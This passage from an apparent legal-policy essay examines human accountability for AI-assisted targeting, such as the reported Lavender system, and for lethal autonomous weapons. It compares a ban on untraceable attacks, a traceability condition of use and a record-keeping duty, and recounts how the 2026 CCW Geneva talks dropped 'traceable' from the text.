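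The same sources said the army had authorized this use of Lavender after staff checked a sample of several hundred targets by hand and found the system was right about 90 percent of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, some 3,700 people on it were wrongly marked. The sources also said superiors had set limits on civilian deaths in advance, allowing up to 15 or 20 for a junior militant.

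The Israeli military rejected this account. It said that it does not use an artificial intelligence system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that the system in question is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and to assess the expected military advantage and civilian harm case by case. Mako and Al-Thani repeat the twenty-second figure and the error rate without mentioning this denial. The allegations rest on anonymous testimony, but a rule requiring independent checks does not show that officers under pressure carried them out. The analysis below applies to any process like the one the sources described, whether or not Lavender worked that way.

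An officer who checks only that the target is a man learns almost nothing about whether he is a combatant. On the fuller definition of traceability to human agency, she cannot answer for the choice of target because she was in no position to know whether it was right. Her approval would still satisfy a rule that required only a named officer, since every strike would trace to someone with the authority to approve it, and a log could record the exact time.

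The trace may instead lead to her superiors. Whoever approved the process after seeing the sample knew that about one recommendation in ten was wrong, and decided that officers could rely on the list without looking at the underlying intelligence. That was a decision by an identifiable person with the relevant knowledge. If investigators traced the attacks only to the latest signature, they would miss that decision and blame a junior officer for following the procedure. Command responsibility might not apply either, because it requires a crime by a subordinate, and there may be none if the junior officers honestly believed that the targets were lawful. Prosecutors would then have to charge the superior for his own part in the attacks.

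Supporters of tracing would still have to decide whether his approval was enough, since he judged the method and never considered any of the people on the list. A state that cares mainly about finding someone to hold accountable could accept his approval, but Sri Lanka and other states that object to letting a machine decide who dies could not.

The American position does better here than its critics might expect, because the draft articles make lawful reliance on a system depend partly on its expected performance, the alternatives and the urgency. A man asleep at home, unlike a missile approaching a ship, does not threaten anyone within seconds. If the system has a known error rate of one in ten and there is time to look at the intelligence, a twenty-second check would be hard to call diligent.

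Applying that standard requires evidence of how people reached their decisions, and the United States does not accept a legal duty to keep any. An investigator would want to know what information the officers saw, how long they looked at it and how often they rejected a recommendation. Review time alone can mislead, because twenty seconds may be plenty for a final check after a week of analysis, and a Phalanx crew may have even less. A military could measure more directly how well officers check recommendations by adding known errors to the list of recommendations and counting how many they catch, as airport security services do with baggage screeners.

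Autonomous weapons would make nominal approval harder to detect. With a system like Lavender, each target has at least one approval, so investigators can compare thousands of decisions and see that they all took a few seconds. A commander who releases munitions to search an area for a day approves once, before anyone knows what the weapons will find. Her signature does not show whether she studied the test reports before signing.

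## Prohibition, condition of use or duty to keep records

Lawmakers could respond in three ways to a commander who signs a launch order without knowing what the weapon may hit. They could forbid the attack, keep the weapon out of service until tests show that investigators could reconstruct a strike, or oblige her force to keep evidence of what she knew. Drawing where possible on phrases from the Geneva drafts, the rules might read:

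- *Ban.* States must not use a lethal autonomous weapon system in an attack unless an identifiable person with authority over the attack is in a position to understand what the system may strike in the circumstances, and can answer for using it.
- *Condition of use.* States must not field a lethal autonomous weapon system until tests show that its functioning and effects are adequately traceable by those responsible for its use.
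- *Record-keeping duty.* For each use of a lethal autonomous weapon system, states must record, as far as feasible, who authorized it and on what information, its settings and software version, and any data it sent back. They must keep these records long enough for an investigation.

The prohibition relies on traceability to human agency, the condition of use relies on technical traceability, and the duty to keep records covers some of both. The four earlier versions of the strike on a civilian bus show how the results of these three options differ.

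| The strike | Ban | Condition of use | Record-keeping duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| An informed commander, full logs | Allows it | Allows it | Met |
| A network with full logs that nobody understood | Forbids it | Allows it | Met, if the logs include the orders |
| An informed commander, a munition that recorded nothing | Allows it | Forbids it, unless other records fill the gap | Met, if the unit kept the order and settings |
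| No informed person and no records | Forbids it | Forbids it | Breached |

### A ban on untraceable attacks

Whether the model ban applies depends on the circumstances, as with the December 2025 prohibition on using LAWS whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit. A munition that was permitted on its own could be prohibited once it took its targets from two other units' sensors, if nobody had studied the combination.

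The ICRC reads the existing rule against indiscriminate attacks as already covering much of this. The model ban would also prohibit attacks in which everyone took reasonable care but nobody was in a position to understand the whole system.

On 2 September 2026, the United States used this overlap to argue against the prohibition on effects that users cannot anticipate and limit. According to the United Nations transcript, the US delegate could work with the concepts of anticipating and limiting but did not support a new prohibition on what existing ones already cover. A ban on untraceable attacks would meet the same objection. If it covers the same attacks as existing law, it is redundant, and if it covers more, its supporters have to justify outlawing attacks by people who were careful. They could answer that the ban would require a force to have someone learn how a network's parts fit together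 before using it. That seems a good reason where the information exists but is scattered among several units. It is weaker where no one could understand the network and using it would harm fewer civilians than the alternatives.

To check compliance, a state would have to test the officer as well as the weapon. Examiners could describe twenty situations from the weapon's trials, such as a bus at dusk or a lorry under camouflage netting, and ask her to predict what the weapon did in each. An officer who had not read the test reports would probably do badly. Other governments would seldom see the results, so they would have to trust the state's word until a strike went wrong.

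The ban is also easier to apply to use than to production. An inspector looking at a munition in a warehouse cannot know whether anyone will understand the attack in which it is used. States were reluctant to ban production even in a simpler case. Paragraph 34 of the September draft would have barred them from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring LAWS that nobody can use in compliance with IHL. Turkey objected that IHL governs the use of weapons and does not generally ban their manufacture, except in specific treaties such as those on chemical weapons and cluster munitions. The chair dropped the paragraph from the revised draft of 3 September, although Cuba said that most delegations in the room had supported it, according to the United Nations transcript of that day.

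### Traceability as a condition of use

Testers can check the condition by firing the weapon on a range and giving the records to a team that was not there. The team would try to establish what the weapon struck, which software version and settings it used, which sensor reading triggered the attack and who ordered it. The testers would then compare the team's answers with the facts, and a state could require correct answers for, say, 19 of 20 trial attacks.

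A target recognizer that contractors keep altering without version numbers would fail a traceability condition. A munition that sends nothing back before it destroys itself would also fail, unless the launch unit's records were enough. A munition could pass by transmitting its last images, but not if the enemy jammed the radio link. Armed forces want autonomous weapons partly because they can operate without that link, so a strict condition could exclude these weapons from the missions where they are most useful.

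The CCW already has a simple rule of this kind. The technical annex to Amended Protocol II forbids parties to use mines made after the protocol took effect unless each is marked with its country of origin, month and year of production, and serial or lot number. These marks trace a mine to its manufacturer, but not to the soldier who laid it. Anyone who digs up a mine can see whether it has the marks, whereas a weapon's technical traceability is a matter of degree.

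States disagreed in September about how to express that degree. The chair had removed "adequately" from the subparagraph on predictability, explainability and traceability because he wanted less ambiguous terms. Turkey wanted the word back, arguing that absolute predictability is unrealistic for learning systems and that a literal reading would require a guarantee nobody can give for any complex system, even one that people operate. France, Singapore, Australia and Japan also wanted "adequately" or a similar qualifier, according to the United Nations transcript of the afternoon session. The United Arab Emirates added that the group had no agreed technical or legal definition of the terms.

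The main objection to the condition is therefore that each government would decide what is adequate for its own weapons. Drafters could reduce this problem by listing the questions that investigators must be able to answer after a strike, as in the test on the range. The list would also avoid the dispute that concerned the United Kingdom, over whether "traceable" refers to a machine's history or to an accountable person. But it would not ensure that anyone understood the weapon before the attack, so the fully logged network would still meet the condition.

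### A duty to keep records

Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security made the most specific proposal for records in the September talks. They suggested a sentence saying that states should retain records, such as operational logs, that would let them recount and review how the weapons functioned. It would have gone into paragraph 47, on internal mechanisms for investigating possible violations. They argued that it would preserve the substance of traceability even if the group could not agree on the subparagraph that contained the word.

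Their sentence concerns how the weapon functioned, so a complete machine log would satisfy it even without the commander's name. The model duty also requires a force to record who authorized the attack and on what information. This would help investigators distinguish a commander who ignored a warning from one who never received it. The duty would not outlaw any weapon. A munition that recorded nothing could stay in service if the unit kept the order, the settings and the test reports it relied on.

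Utrecht University cited no precedents, but two of the CCW's own protocols contain duties to keep records. Article 9 of Amended Protocol II requires parties to a conflict to record all information about their minefields, mines and booby traps. For mines that soldiers lay by hand, the technical annex requires the record to give the location relative to at least two reference points, the type and number of mines, the type of fuse, and the date and time of laying. Units must hold copies at a level of command high enough to keep the records safe. For mines that aircraft or artillery scatter, the record must give an estimated location, the number and types of mines, the date and time of laying, and the time until they self-destruct.

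Article 4 of Protocol V on explosive remnants of war, adopted in 2003, requires parties to record and retain information on their use of explosive ordnance "to the maximum extent possible and as far as practicable". The protocol's technical annex recommends recording the areas they targeted, the approximate number and type of munitions, and where unexploded ones probably lie. A loitering munition with an explosive warhead is explosive ordnance, so a party that launches one already has to keep some record of it.

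The United States and Russia have joined both protocols, and so have accepted that a weapons treaty may require armed forces to keep records during a war. But these records are meant to help people find and clear explosives. Neither protocol requires a force to record why a weapon selected a target or what its commander knew. Protocol V also leaves much room for gaps in the records, since a force under fire can often say that recording was not practicable.

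A state's own inspectors could easily check compliance with a duty to keep records, for example by picking ten launches at random and asking for the file on each. Outsiders would find this much harder because the state that used the weapon would hold the evidence against itself. This is the main objection to relying on records alone. A rule could allow courts to draw inferences against a state that loses its records, as the International Court of Justice did against Albania when Albania alone controlled the evidence.

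Amended Protocol II suggests another remedy. Once active hostilities end, a party must give the other side and the UN Secretary-General its information on mines it laid in areas it no longer controls. It may delay this for security reasons while either side's forces remain on the other's territory. States could release launch records for autonomous weapons in a similar way. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey said on 4 September that nothing in the final report should require states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. That list does not include names, times or target settings, although many armed forces would want to keep them secret too.

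### "Traceable" in the drafts

The chair's drafts never contained a separate ban on untraceable weapons. Traceability came closest to being part of a prohibition in the version of 26 November 2024. *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the 'rolling text'*, a briefing by the British campaign group Article 36, described the draft's rules on human control as a "two-tier structure of positive obligation and prohibition" and listed predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability among the elements of control. A ban on systems without enough control might therefore have covered some untraceable ones, but only as part of a wider judgement about control.

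The chair revised the part on control in March 2025 and reissued the whole text in May, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. By 18 December, the GGE on LAWS text no longer called for effects to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible for a weapon's use. Instead, it called for effects that they could adequately anticipate and control. People anticipate and control effects before and during an attack, so the new wording did not cover reconstructing the attack afterwards.

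The chair told observers at an online meeting on 28 January 2026 that he had streamlined the part on control to avoid duplication and had separated legal from ethical obligations (Acheson, 2026, *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*). Some participants wanted the missing terms back. Human Rights Watch argued that all four properties are essential to meaningful human control over force. It wanted the deleted sentence restored among the measures that states should take, so even Human Rights Watch was not seeking a ban based on traceability alone.

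The terms returned in the draft final report, which the chair circulated on 7 July, according to the UN disarmament office (UNODA). They were now among the risk-reduction measures, in a paragraph about understanding what the weapons can and cannot do. This became paragraph 40 in the chair's August suggestions, with "traceable" in subparagraph (c). The prohibitions were in paragraphs 31 to 34, as the ICRC (2026) noted in its August working paper. States "should" take the measures in paragraph 40, so "traceable" was part of a recommendation.

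On 2 September the chair acknowledged that the terms were a problem for some delegations, but said that others considered them a crucial condition for using these weapons lawfully. He asked delegations to look for compromises instead of arguing over whether to delete the subparagraph. His revised draft the next day dropped "explainable" and kept "traceable", "predictable" and "reliable".

### The last night in September

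The final report dropped all references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). The group had also removed references to design and development, cut a reference to ethical considerations, and narrowed the text from international law in general to IHL. The report is dated 4 September because the chair proposed stopping the clock that evening, but the meeting ended in the early hours of the 5th.

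The Washington Post described the last day of the closed talks in a report of 26 September, based on documents and three people familiar with the negotiations. According to *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), a summary by the Indian news agency IANS, the American and Russian delegations spent nearly 15 hours revising the text. They removed requirements that the weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner and that people review targets identified by artificial intelligence before an attack. Each delegation had about ten legal experts, nearly twice the number in many other delegations. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a summary for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, reports that smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes. The US State Department and the Russian foreign ministry did not answer the newspaper's questions.

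These accounts do not show who removed the word "traceable". Human Rights Watch blamed "certain states, including Russia and the United States" for weakening the text in general, and both summaries of the Post's report mention only "predictable" and "reliable". The United States and Russia had objected to the subparagraph two days earlier, so they probably welcomed the deletion. But they may not have been alone, since China had also proposed removing the word, and Israel and India had doubts about it.

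According to the United Nations transcript of the preparatory committee's meeting the following week, the chair listed among the agreed elements a requirement that people can understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. The American proposal of 2 September similarly called for effects that "can be understood". Understanding a weapon beforehand serves part of the purpose of a ban on untraceable attacks, but it gives investigators nothing to examine afterwards. The chair did not mention records, though such a brief summary could easily omit a sentence about logs.

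Tan also reports that several provisions of the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons resemble the language deleted in Geneva. This fits the American position that good practice need not become an international standard. Because that language was deleted, the Pentagon could drop these safeguards in its revision of the directive without violating anything agreed in Geneva.

The main campaigners accepted the report despite the deletions. On 4 September Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged states to adopt the draft as it stood or strengthen it, warning that anything less would undo years of progress. Three days later it called the weaker text a sufficient foundation for negotiations. It counted 76 states that now wanted to negotiate a binding instrument, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties. Starting treaty talks evidently mattered more to these governments and campaigners than keeping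 any single term.

### An instrument to "elaborate" by 2028

The September report recommended that the parties, at the review conference of 16 to 20 November, consider and endorse the elements, without prejudice to later discussions, and decide by consensus how the group's work would continue. Russia, still opposed to new restrictions, told the preparatory committee that it wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion. Austria replied that another mandate only to deliberate would not resolve the remaining disagreements.

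Løvold (2026) recounts in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority at the conference initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states supported a one-year deadline. Løvold, who writes the newsletter Spoiler Alert, is openly critical of the outcome. By Thursday evening, the operative parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which mark wording that diplomats have not agreed on. The word "protocol" was later changed to "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements".

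At about 2:00 on Saturday morning, the delegations were considering a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", although the convention's full title begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions". By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" in the text, and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

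The expert group received a mandate for 2027 and 2028. JURIST reports that the group will draft provisions and recommend whether the parties should adopt a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The United States had favoured voluntary norms over treaty prohibitions. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing IHL already governs these weapons. Switzerland, which presided, called the compromise a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported such an instrument or were open to negotiating one.

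Delegations can still propose a ban on untraceable attacks under the new mandate, but opponents can point out that the conference chose not to mention prohibitions. A condition of use would also have to overcome the objections that led to the removal of paragraph 40(c), even though that paragraph was only a recommendation.

A duty to keep records seems the easiest of the three to agree on, because the United States thinks logs can help accountability and both it and Russia have accepted recording duties in other protocols. Agreement would still be difficult, because Russia wanted to delete the whole paragraph to which Utrecht University proposed adding its sentence on logs, and the United States opposed making that paragraph an obligation. A duty worded with "should" and "as far as practicable" might win consensus, but a state could then keep few records without breaking it.

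Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW, as supporters of the ban on anti-personnel mines did. A separate treaty could contain any of the three rules without Russian or American consent. It would bind only the states that joined, which might not include those whose military records investigators most wanted to see.
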